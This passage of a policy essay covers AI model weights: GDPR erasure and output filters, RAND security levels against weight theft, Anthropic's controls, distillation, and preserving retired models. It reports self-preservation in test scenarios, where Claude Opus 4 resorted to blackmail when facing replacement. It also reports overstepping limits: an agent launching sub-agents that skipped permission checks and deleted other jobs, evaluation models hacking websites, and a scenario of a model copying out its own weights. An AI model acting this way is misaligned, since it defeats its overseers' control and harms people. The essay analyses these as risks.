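However, legal protection may depend more on what people can find out than on what a model contains. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice required Google to stop showing certain results for searches of a person's name, even if the original pages stayed online. This protected the person by making the information harder for strangers to find. American injunctions should likewise be no broader than needed to cure the harm, so a judge satisfied that a filter worked would have little reason to order the model destroyed.

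This reply is convincing for a company that runs the model on its own servers and tests the filter regularly. It is much weaker for published weights, which anyone can run without the filter. The *Google Spain* comparison is also limited, because Google could argue that someone else was responsible for the original page, while a developer controls both its filter and the model that holds the data.

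### What developers do with erasure requests

People can use an online form to ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI weighs these requests against the public's interest in the information, and does not retrain a model for each one. It usually filters the output and leaves the person's data out of future training.

Output filters can be crude. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Another was David Mayer, a common name that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. In an April 2024 complaint, the privacy group noyb said that OpenAI had refused to correct a public figure's date of birth, and that the company said it could not block the wrong date without also blocking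 everything else about him.

If a developer only leaves data out of the next training run, the current model stays in use. The FTC accepted a similar arrangement from Amazon in 2023, after accusing it of keeping children's voice recordings to train its Alexa assistant. Amazon could not use recordings to build or improve models once it was required to delete them, but it did not have to destroy existing models. The next model may still learn the removed data, because a new crawl can collect the same page again unless the developer keeps a list of what to exclude. Developers also train new models partly on the outputs of old ones, and those outputs can contain facts that the developers removed from the corpus.

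Whether this satisfies the GDPR depends first on whether the weights contain personal data, which is disputed. If they do, the duty of erasure covers them too. The developer normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, or three for complex requests. Article 17 has exceptions, for example for freedom of expression, but none for erasure that is too expensive.

A filter looks more like what the GDPR calls restriction of processing. Under Article 18, a person can in some circumstances require an organisation to keep data but stop using it. Recital 67 gives making data unavailable to users as one way to do this. Since the GDPR treats restriction and erasure as separate rights, a developer will find it hard to argue that a filter alone counts as erasure.

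Developers have a better argument about what regulators should order. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 says that authorities may order a company to erase unlawfully processed data, or even the whole model, but must take proportionality into account. A regulator could therefore accept a tested filter as a temporary measure if the developer agrees to exclude the data from the next model and withdraw the old one by a fixed date. The developer would need a separate justification for any weights it kept after withdrawal.

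## Protecting model weights from theft: the RAND security levels in practice

A regulator can make a company destroy its copy of a model, but has no power over a copy that a foreign intelligence service has stolen. Since 2024, many developers and their critics have used RAND's five-level scale to rate the developers' defences against theft. On that scale, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly could not keep out a determined state.

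Running a stolen model takes far fewer resources than building one (RAND, 2024). Building GPT-4 took OpenAI thousands of years of processor time and reportedly cost $78 million. A rival would also need the training data and the researchers' methods. A thief needs only chips and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which he may be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as FineWeb held at its release. The most powerful models now cost billions of dollars to develop, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), so a thief saves far more. He can also train away the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

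In 2024 RAND counted one known weight leak, and arguably two, among the most capable models of their time. In March 2023 people began sharing Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company had offered it to selected researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. Both leaks apparently began with someone who had been given the files, so better protection against hackers would not have prevented them.

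Weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets because they fill terabytes, which makes copying them slow and conspicuous, and most people who use a model never need to read the file. By contrast, many engineers need to know the architecture and can memorise it, and much of the training corpus comes from public websites.

### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of reaching the weights, such as stealing passwords, bribing staff and tampering with equipment before delivery. They included a vector if they found a real case of its use, if most experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts estimated how well five classes of attacker could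 carry out each one.

Each security level should probably stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones. The table gives RAND's rough upper limit on what each class can spend on a single operation, and the main defences each level adds.

| Level | Attacker | Resources | Main defences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security practice, such as prompt software updates |
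| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Thorough company-wide security, with encryption and monitoring |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | Few central copies, restricted interfaces, checks on insiders |
| SL4 | State agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated systems, protected hardware, strict control of premises and suppliers |
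| SL5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Near-total isolation, purpose-built hardware, extreme limits on access |

At SL3, a developer keeps the weights in a few monitored places and lets very few people read them directly. Researchers work through an interface that runs their experiments and returns the results but not the weights. The developer also watches for staff who might steal the weights or be forced to, and hires outside specialists to attack its systems and report what they find.

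SL4 assumes that attackers already control some of the company's software. One defence is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and releases the key only to software it has verified. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. The company also has to control who enters the building and who makes and delivers its equipment.

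At SL5, the systems that hold the weights have almost no connection to the outside. In 2024 RAND did not expect any company to reach this level without help from government security agencies, and thought some of the hardware would take years to develop.

The RAND security levels are more a shared vocabulary than a measurement. RAND describes its classes as points on a continuum and its estimates as rough averages of opinions that sometimes differed sharply. RAND doesn't certify companies, so two assessors could assign the same company different levels.

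AI may also be making the classes out of date, because RAND defined them largely by numbers of people and sums of money. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude for hacking, concludes that AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. If one person with AI agents can do the work of ten, a defence designed to stop one person without them may fail, even if the attacker's budget has not changed.

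### Limits on outgoing data

Because weights are large, a developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. The time needed is the size of the file divided by the rate. At 100 kilobytes a second, a two-terabyte model takes

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20,000,000 seconds ≈ 231 days

The table also shows a compressed copy a quarter of that size, which would probably still work well enough to be worth stealing.

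| Outgoing rate | Full copy, 2 TB | Compressed copy, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 58 days |

A chatbot can work within a tight limit on outgoing data because text takes up little space. A user who receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes each uses 200 bytes a second, so 100 kilobytes a second is enough for 500 users at once. But a company with a million simultaneous users needs 200 megabytes a second, which is enough to send out two terabytes of weights in under three hours. The limit therefore has to apply separately to each group of servers that holds a copy of the weights, so that an attacker who breaks into one group gains little. Services that generate video need much more bandwidth, so the limit protects them less.

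Slowing a theft helps only if the developer detects it before it finishes. The developer needs monitoring that will detect an unexplained transfer within the 58 days, not the 231, and has to enforce the limit on equipment the attacker cannot reconfigure. The limit does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the higher levels require guards and searches as well as network controls.

### Anthropic's ten controls

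Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is unusually specific about how the company protects its model weights. It lists ten controls that work as successive barriers.

Suppose a criminal sends an Anthropic engineer a link to a fake login page. The engineer signs in with a hardware key that responds only to the genuine site, so the criminal learns nothing useful. If the criminal sends a malicious program instead, the engineer's laptop blocks it because the company has not approved it. If the criminal obtains a valid login token, Anthropic's systems reject it when it comes from an unapproved device or network location. Privileged users also have to sign in again every hour.

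A criminal who got past all this would still have access to only one part of the network. To reach the weights, he would need a second employee to approve his request. Storage rules would then stop him from saving the weights outside the company's own systems, and bandwidth limits would slow any transfer. Central monitoring software also looks for unusual activity throughout.

The benefit of having many controls depends on how independent they are. In a hypothetical system with four controls that each stop 70% of attempts and fail independently, about 0.8% of attempts (0.3⁴) would succeed. Insiders are much harder to stop because their jobs can already get them past several controls. An insider with an approved laptop, a valid login and a colleague's routine approval has passed three of the four, and would succeed 30% of the time.

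Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. The company says they do not cover sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. It also excludes states that target it specifically, and about ten other groups with comparable resources.

Anthropic repeated these exclusions in its next risk report, in August 2026. According to a security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company said no leading developer could yet withstand such attackers. It listed the same ten controls but blacked out caveats about six of them, without saying which six. Withholding the caveats is reasonable, since they would help a thief find weaknesses, but without them outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

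Anthropic expects the risk of weight theft to grow. It is adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than its defences. It also argues that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes off other ways of getting at its models' abilities.

### AI agents as insiders

RAND's five classes of attackers are groups of people, but developers now give their own models access to sensitive systems. An AI agent that works with an employee's login is in some ways an insider. Anthropic's February report includes a scenario in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, and rates the overall risk of sabotage by its models as very low but not negligible.

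Some of the safeguards against this were weak. The February report says that most employees who used Claude to write code let it make changes and run simple commands without asking them first. When staff did review commands, they no longer looked carefully because they seldom found anything malicious.

In an incident described in the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging the employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The deletions alerted Anthropic, which believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. The report does not suggest that the agent tried to take any weights, but the incident matters for weight security because an agent that caused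 less disruption might have gone unnoticed.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out. He notes that during one evaluation its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic found out only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. That evaluation did not run where the weights are kept, so the comparison is imperfect, but the late discovery suggests that Anthropic should not count on noticing an escape at once.

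### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify this, and neither company immediately replied to the agency.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, made a similar claim under her own name. Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* as saying that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that they could do much more and should be required to.

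Neither company appears to have disputed the rating. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, but that defending them against states would take more and required cooperation with government. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, as ProtoThema reports.

The assessments reportedly put Anthropic just below SL3, and its own statements make that plausible. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, but Anthropic excludes the insiders with the best access from the attackers it aims to stop. A company that meets the standard for criminals but not for these insiders would be just below SL3. There is less public evidence for OpenAI, because its reply did not say which attackers its protections should stop.

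The report came two days after the US National Security Agency (NSA) had warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. Officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. It matters for model weights because a model that can help break codes is worth more to a foreign intelligence service, and because developers rely on encryption to protect stored weights. A spy who copies an encrypted file today might be able to read it later. ProtoThema notes that foreign services may already be collecting other encrypted data to decrypt later. Stronger encryption protects the files a developer still holds, but not copies already taken.

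### What laws and company policies require

The law does not require developers to reach any particular RAND level. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice gives more detail for companies that sign its safety and security chapter. They must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups, and choose measures to match. They must maintain the protection until they publish the weights or securely delete them. If the weights are stolen, they should send the AI Office a first report within five days of finding out.

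A signatory therefore has to plan for insider threats, but how it handles them and whether it also plans for attacks by states depend on its own assessment of its models. The AI Office can challenge that assessment, but its enforcement powers are too new to tell how strict it will be.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. Developers can face civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow their own framework. A developer that published modest protections and kept to them would comply.

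SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied a model and used it for espionage, SB 53 might not require the developer to tell anyone. The GDPR's reporting duty would apply only if the weights contained personal data.

Companies' own policies tie security to what a model can do. The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help people make biological weapons and roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic has its own tiers, and the stronger one, ASL-3, covers its most capable models. Earlier editions of its policy listed the controls each tier required, but the company dropped these lists in the 2026 version because it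 found them too rigid. Anthropic can now replace an outdated control quickly, but outsiders have fewer specific commitments to hold it to.

### What SL5 would take

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility designed to run trained models and keep out even the most capable states. The design would split the system into strictly separate parts, some joined by data diodes, which physically let data travel in only one direction. It would keep each component as simple as possible and use mathematical proof (formal methods) to check that the critical ones work as specified.

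RAND argues that developers could build such centres now with proven technology, a more optimistic view of SL5 than it took in 2024. But the design covers a narrower problem, because the centres would only run models and would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most commercial services, by contrast, change their software constantly and have to reach millions of customers.

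The centre also would not protect copies kept elsewhere. Before a model reaches the building, its developer has trained it on thousands of chips, saved many intermediate versions and let researchers experiment on them. A spy would target the least protected copy. To get the full benefit of the centre, the developer would have to apply similar protection to training and research, where it is hardest to do.

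A developer also has to protect its methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the RAND framework to the techniques that make models better. Such an insight can leak in a few lines of code or a brief conversation, so bandwidth limits don't help. The paper identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five insight security levels. Its main recommendation is compartmentalisation, in which each researcher learns only what they need to know. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company practice. The top two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

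These restrictions would slow research. AI researchers make progress partly by hearing what colleagues in other teams have tried and by running experiments without asking permission. According to Gupta, Rosen says that reaching the necessary level would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access, and that this could delay new models.

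A rough calculation shows why a company might hesitate to adopt strict security. Suppose it slowed the company's research by 10%, or 1.2 months over a year, and a theft would give a rival six months of progress. Counting only lost lead, the security would be worth it if it cut the annual chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6). A company that put the chance of theft below 20% would rationally accept the risk, and it would be even less willing to slow its research if its American competitors did not have to.

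This calculation leaves out harm to anyone but the developer. If a stolen model helps a government break into hospitals abroad, the harm falls on the hospitals. This is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the state should require more. A rule covering all the leading developers would also remove their fear of falling behind each other, though not behind companies in other countries. Rosen adds that government would have to share classified threat assessments and security expertise, since no company can find out on its own what a foreign intelligence service is planning.

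### Copying without theft

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the weaker one can learn the intermediate steps as well.

Distillation is a normal technique that companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. LawAI notes that Elon Musk, in the trial between him and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that AI companies generally do this to each other. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

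Developers object when rivals secretly distill their models on a large scale. Anthropic defines a distillation attack as "the unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train another model, carried out by circumventing controls such as regional restrictions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

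Limits on outgoing data could not have prevented this. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total about 64 gigabytes of text, roughly 3% of the size of a two-terabyte model. The text also leaves the company as ordinary answers to customers. The developer has to detect suspicious patterns across many accounts, which is one reason to keep interaction logs.

A distilled model is a partial copy that usually remains weaker than the original and seldom keeps its safeguards. Making one requires a reasonably good starting model and computing power for the extra training. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its protections against misuse, such as the development of biological weapons, and that the danger grows if their developers publish the weights. This argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but it is sound up to a point,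 because a developer who collects answers about coding has no particular reason to collect refusals too.

Anthropic has tried to make Claude's outputs less useful for training other models. Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest public models, a smaller model also rewrites the short passages Claude writes between steps of a task. To test these measures, Anthropic trained other models on real Claude transcripts. The measures clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

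Defenses against distillation that hide some of Claude's working also make it harder for honest users to check why it reached a conclusion. If distillation becomes too difficult, a government-backed rival may decide to steal the weights instead, so developers cannot treat distillation and theft as separate problems.

### Whether open models make secrecy pointless

Several developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights for anyone to download. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), researchers say that China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States. If a hostile government can download a model almost as good as Claude, it is fair to ask why Anthropic should slow its research to stop that government from stealing Claude. The security blogger who reviewed the August report makes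 a similar complaint about Mythos 5, which, because of its hacking ability, Anthropic offers by invitation only. The blogger thinks equally capable models, such as the Chinese GLM 5.3, are freely available.

The objection that securing weights is pointless holds for models that open ones have already matched. RAND accepts that there is no value in guarding copies of weights that anyone can download. The EU's Code of Practice goes further and exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is openly available.

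The case for protecting weights is much stronger for models that are still ahead, because secrecy gains time, and a few months can be valuable. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release and started Project Glasswing, which uses such models to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers can exploit them. A thief with the weights could start looking for the same flaws at once. The strongest models may never reach the public. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which it planned to use only inside the company. thezvi, who thinks this model may be the best in the world, says its theft would be extremely bad.

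How much protection a model needs therefore depends on how far ahead of open models it is, and that lead usually shrinks. A developer could reasonably keep its newest model under SL4 conditions and relax them once open models had caught up. It would still have reasons to guard the old weights, which may contain personal data or song lyrics and may reveal methods that its newer models also use. It should also be slow to relax the conditions, because it can quickly move the weights to a less secure server later but cannot undo a theft.

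## Keeping the weights of retired models: Anthropic's preservation commitment

AI companies replace their models often and must decide whether to keep guarding the old weights or delete them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. No other leading developer appears to have made such a general promise. Keeping the weights could help researchers and investigators, but it could conflict with laws that may require a company to destroy a model.

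### What happens when a company retires a model

Customers lose access to a retired model, usually after a period of notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days, according to Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026). Once a model is retired, software that still requests it gets an error. Google, however, planned to redirect requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), so customers' software would keep running but might give different answers.

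After a developer ends access to a model, it can archive the weights, delete them, or publish them for anyone to run. Archiving lets the developer bring the model back later, but it cannot reverse deletion or publication. Complete deletion may also involve other companies. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own services in February 2026, but Google Cloud scheduled a later shutdown, as Ku and Siddiqui (2026) note in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*.

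Archiving a model is much cheaper than keeping it in service. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing two terabytes of weights costs about $40 a month. Serving the model requires holding the same weights in the memory of at least seven chips with 288 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that costs about $15,000 a month, even if hardly anyone uses the model.

### What Anthropic promised

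Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* commits it to keeping the weights of all publicly released models and, from November 2025 onwards, all models "deployed for significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment does not define significant use, and it does not cover versions saved during training or experimental models that few staff use. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its models to behave, makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement.

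Anthropic gave four reasons for softening the effects of retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 responded to the prospect of replacement by appealing for its survival, and when the scenario left no other option, it resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail. A model might have less reason to do this if its replacement were not final. The last reason, which Anthropic raised "most speculatively", is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

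An archive alone does little for users and outside researchers, who need to run the model. It fits the last two reasons for preservation better, since a stored model could be revived. But the safety benefit depends on whether a model has learned of the promise and whether this changes its behaviour, and Anthropic's announcement includes no test results on either.

The company also promised to interview each model before retirement and to preserve a report with the weights. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its retirement were generally neutral, but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then developed both, but did not promise to act on models' requests.

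Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still choose the model in the Claude app and developers can request access. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter after the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users. The company reviews the newsletter's essays but does not edit them. It has not committed to doing the same for other models, and has since retired several, including Claude Opus 4 in June 2026.

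The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the promise an excellent first step that went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but said Anthropic still had to find practical ways to preserve access. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, objects to retirement itself. The group's tests suggest that older Claude models are strongly averse to it and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Another explanation is that Anthropic trained them to write about retirement more calmly, which it has said is part of its approach. Both the tests and Anthropic's interviews rely on what models write when asked, and Anthropic acknowledges that the interview context can bias the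 answers.

### What other developers have said

When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, CEO Sam Altman wrote on X that the company would keep the weights on a "special hard drive" for future historians. That promise covers one model and sets no terms. OpenAI's public notices deal mainly with access. For example, its *Model release notes* explain that it is retiring older models with limited usage to serve newer ones better. In a post on the company's forum, *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer asks OpenAI to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights.

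The demand is strongest for GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it again on 13 February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep it. Many users gave reasons that a better model would not address, such as a way of working or a relationship they had built up over months.

In October 2026 one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, without the training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI would then not have to keep serving the model, and users would no longer depend on the company. The campaigner also complained that OpenAI had retired the model as obsolete but considered it too valuable to ever release.

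There are reasons besides age to keep weights private. If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, anyone could run the model without OpenAI's filters. OpenAI has also cited users' lower emotional reliance on GPT-5 as an improvement over GPT-4o, and it could not reduce that reliance in copies of GPT-4o it no longer controlled. The Munich court found that GPT-4o contains protected song lyrics, so unless the ruling is overturned on appeal, publishing the weights in Germany would mean distributing copies of those lyrics.

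xAI has published some older models. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, and its owner, Elon Musk, said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. However, a table in Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, still lists Grok 3 as a commercial model, which xAI retired in May 2026. Google publishes the earliest dates on which it may shut models down, but appears to have no public policy on their weights. In Kim's comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, only Anthropic has committed to keeping them.

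Outsiders seldom press AI providers to say what they do with the weights of retired models. For example, *Silent Updates* (2026) offers a checklist of what providers should disclose, with six questions on retirement. These cover matters such as notice periods and how long a provider supports each model, but not what happens to the weights.

### Reasons to keep old weights

Scientists often publish results that nobody can repeat because the AI model they used is no longer available. Wolfrath and colleagues counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers from 2022 to March 2026. In 42% of them, the provider had retired the model by the time of publication or was due to retire it within two years. Of 172 papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after its retirement. Archived weights help only if the developer gives researchers access to them. Wolfrath and colleagues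 therefore recommend open-weight models for work that others will need to repeat over many years, with a copy of the weights stored alongside the paper.

Investigators may also need a model long after it is retired. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with GPT-4o. The logs show what the model wrote to him, but to find out how readily it gave such replies, an expert would have to run the version he used, with the same instructions and filters. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times, and in April 2025 it withdrew one update because the model had become too flattering. Wu notes that the last version in ChatGPT never got a dated copy that developers could keep using. OpenAI may have kept one internally, but the public cannot tell whether it did.

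A newer model is poor evidence of how a retired one behaved. Ku and Siddiqui gave two models the same 50 cases to approve or decline. The second model, which the hosting company Groq had recommended as a replacement for the first, reversed 19 of the first model's decisions. The models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a rejected applicant could not test the second model to show that the first had treated her unfairly. The EU's AI Act would not help her get the first model either. For high-risk systems, it requires companies to keep certain documents for ten years and logs for at least six months, but it does not require them to keep the model.

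In copyright cases, the weights are evidence as well as the thing in dispute. The New York Times, for example, wants GPT models destroyed but may need them to show what they memorised. A developer accused of copying may need the weights just as much, to show that they do not contain a passage.

### Reasons to delete them

A company that keeps weights forever can never stop protecting them. An archive is easier to guard than a model in service, because it can sit on encrypted drives with no network connection and few people need access to it. But the company still has to replace ageing drives, renew the encryption as code-breaking improves, and keep the software that runs the model. Each time it opens the archive for research, it creates another opportunity for theft. This puts Anthropic's reasons for keeping weights in tension, since researchers need a copy they can use, whereas keeping revival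 possible only requires that a copy survive.

Any personal data in a model's weights stays sensitive long after the model is outdated. The GDPR's storage limitation principle requires a company to justify keeping such data. For a commercial model, the usual justification is that customers are using it, which no longer applies after retirement. Anthropic could cite research or legal claims instead, but it would struggle to justify in advance keeping every model's weights indefinitely.

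On the other hand, retirement greatly reduces the risk to the people whose data is in the weights, because the public can no longer query the model. A regulator might accept an archive for that reason, especially if the company first tested the model for memorised personal data. The company would also have to archive the filters it had added in response to erasure requests, because otherwise a revived model could again reveal details that the company had agreed to suppress.

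Opponents in a lawsuit can also demand archived weights as evidence. A company may no longer be free to delete a model once it expects to be sued, so it needs a deletion rule that it set earlier and follows routinely.

### A deletion order against a request for evidence

Suppose a developer retires a model and archives the weights. An American court later finds that the developer trained the model on pirated medical textbooks, and orders it to destroy every copy within 30 days. A week later the European AI Office uses its power under the AI Act to demand access to the model for evaluation, because it is investigating whether the model helped criminals attack a hospital. Obeying the court at once would destroy the Office's evidence, but keeping the weights would risk punishment for contempt of court.

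A preservation promise like Anthropic's would not help the developer, because a court order overrides a voluntary promise. The developer should tell both authorities immediately and ask the court to change its order. American copyright law allows a court to order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies, so the court could order one copy of the weights moved to an independent custodian.

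Under such an order, the developer would delete its working copies, its backups and the copies on its cloud suppliers' servers. The custodian would keep the last copy encrypted and offline, and would share the key with the Office but not the developer. The Office could then run its tests in a closed facility. The developer might have to supply software and staff to run the model, under supervision. When the investigation ended, or on a date set by the court, the custodian would destroy the copy and certify that it had done so.

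This should satisfy most of the publishers' interests, since the developer could no longer profit from the model. They could fairly object that investigations drag on, so the Office should have to justify any extension to the court. If the court refused to allow a custodian, the developer could invite the Office to run its tests before the 30 days ended and preserve the results. Ku and Siddiqui recommend preparing for this kind of loss while the model is still available, by recording its decisions and testing how they change when the facts change. These records would leave out anything that nobody thought to record or test in time.

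The case is harder if the court ordered deletion because the model had memorised patients' records, since the patients are exposed to a leak for every further month the copy is kept. The GDPR would probably still allow the custodian's copy, because the Office's demand creates a legal duty under EU law, and complying with such a duty is an exception to the right to erasure. In privacy cases, the court should set a shorter deadline and allow only tests that do not reveal patients' details.

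Courts and regulators could avoid much of this by writing an exception for other legal duties into deletion orders from the start, like the one in the *Bartz* settlement. For weights, the exception should also require the company to name the duty, use the retained copy only to fulfil that duty, and delete the copy afterwards.

### What a retention schedule would specify

A retention schedule for weights needs separate rules for the different versions a developer holds. The periods in the table are proposals. The ten-year period matches how long signatories of the EU's Code of Practice keep their documentation.

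| Weights | Main reason to keep them | Possible rule | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version of a released model | Research, incidents, lawsuits | Ten years after retirement, then a review every few years | Anthropic: at least the company's lifetime |
| Earlier versions that users received | Incidents and lawsuits involving that version | Same as the final version | None known that names them separately |
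| Intermediate checkpoints | Finding when a behaviour appeared; cheaper retraining | A small selection until retirement; the rest until the final model passes its tests | None known |
| Unreleased models in regular internal use | Incidents inside the company | Same as released models | Anthropic: at least its lifetime, if internal use is significant |
| Experimental and abandoned models | Checking research results | One year, unless part of an incident or a published study | None known |
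| Customers' fine-tuned versions | The customer's own records | Return or delete, as the customer chooses | None known |

Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that engineers save during training so that they can resume after a fault. A run that saved two terabytes every six hours for 90 days would produce 360 checkpoints, or 720 terabytes. Storing them all would cost about $14,400 a month at the earlier price, and the later ones would be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Keeping one in 20 would cut the cost to $720 a month and still let researchers see roughly when the model learned a particular skill. Some open projects publish their checkpoints to support research rather than to follow a retention rule. The nonprofit EleutherAI, for example, released 154 for each of its Pythia models.

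When OpenAI shuts down a base model, the versions that customers paid to train further on their own data stop working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A hospital that had trained a version on patient letters would lose access to it, but would not know from this whether OpenAI had deleted it. That matters because the model may have memorised some of the letters. Before training starts, the contract should specify whether OpenAI will delete the customer's version.

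The schedule should also specify when each period begins, since different platforms can retire the same model on different dates. It should list who can open the archive and who can suspend deletion for a lawsuit or an investigation. Alongside the weights, the developer needs to keep the software, standing instructions and filters that made up the service, and a digital fingerprint of the weights file.

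A preservation commitment should also cover what happens to the weights if the company closes. Anthropic has promised to keep them for at least as long as it exists, but in a bankruptcy they would be an asset that creditors could sell, perhaps to a buyer with weaker security. A developer could arrange in advance for a custodian to take the archive, with money set aside to guard it, or for someone to destroy it. No leading developer appears to have published such a plan.

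## Chats kept for training: Anthropic's 2025 change of consumer terms

Until 2025, Anthropic trained its models only on chats from consumers who had opted in. On 28 August 2025, it announced that it would ask all its consumer users for permission to train on their chats, with the option set to yes by default. It would keep the chats for five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they did not.

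### How Anthropic asked

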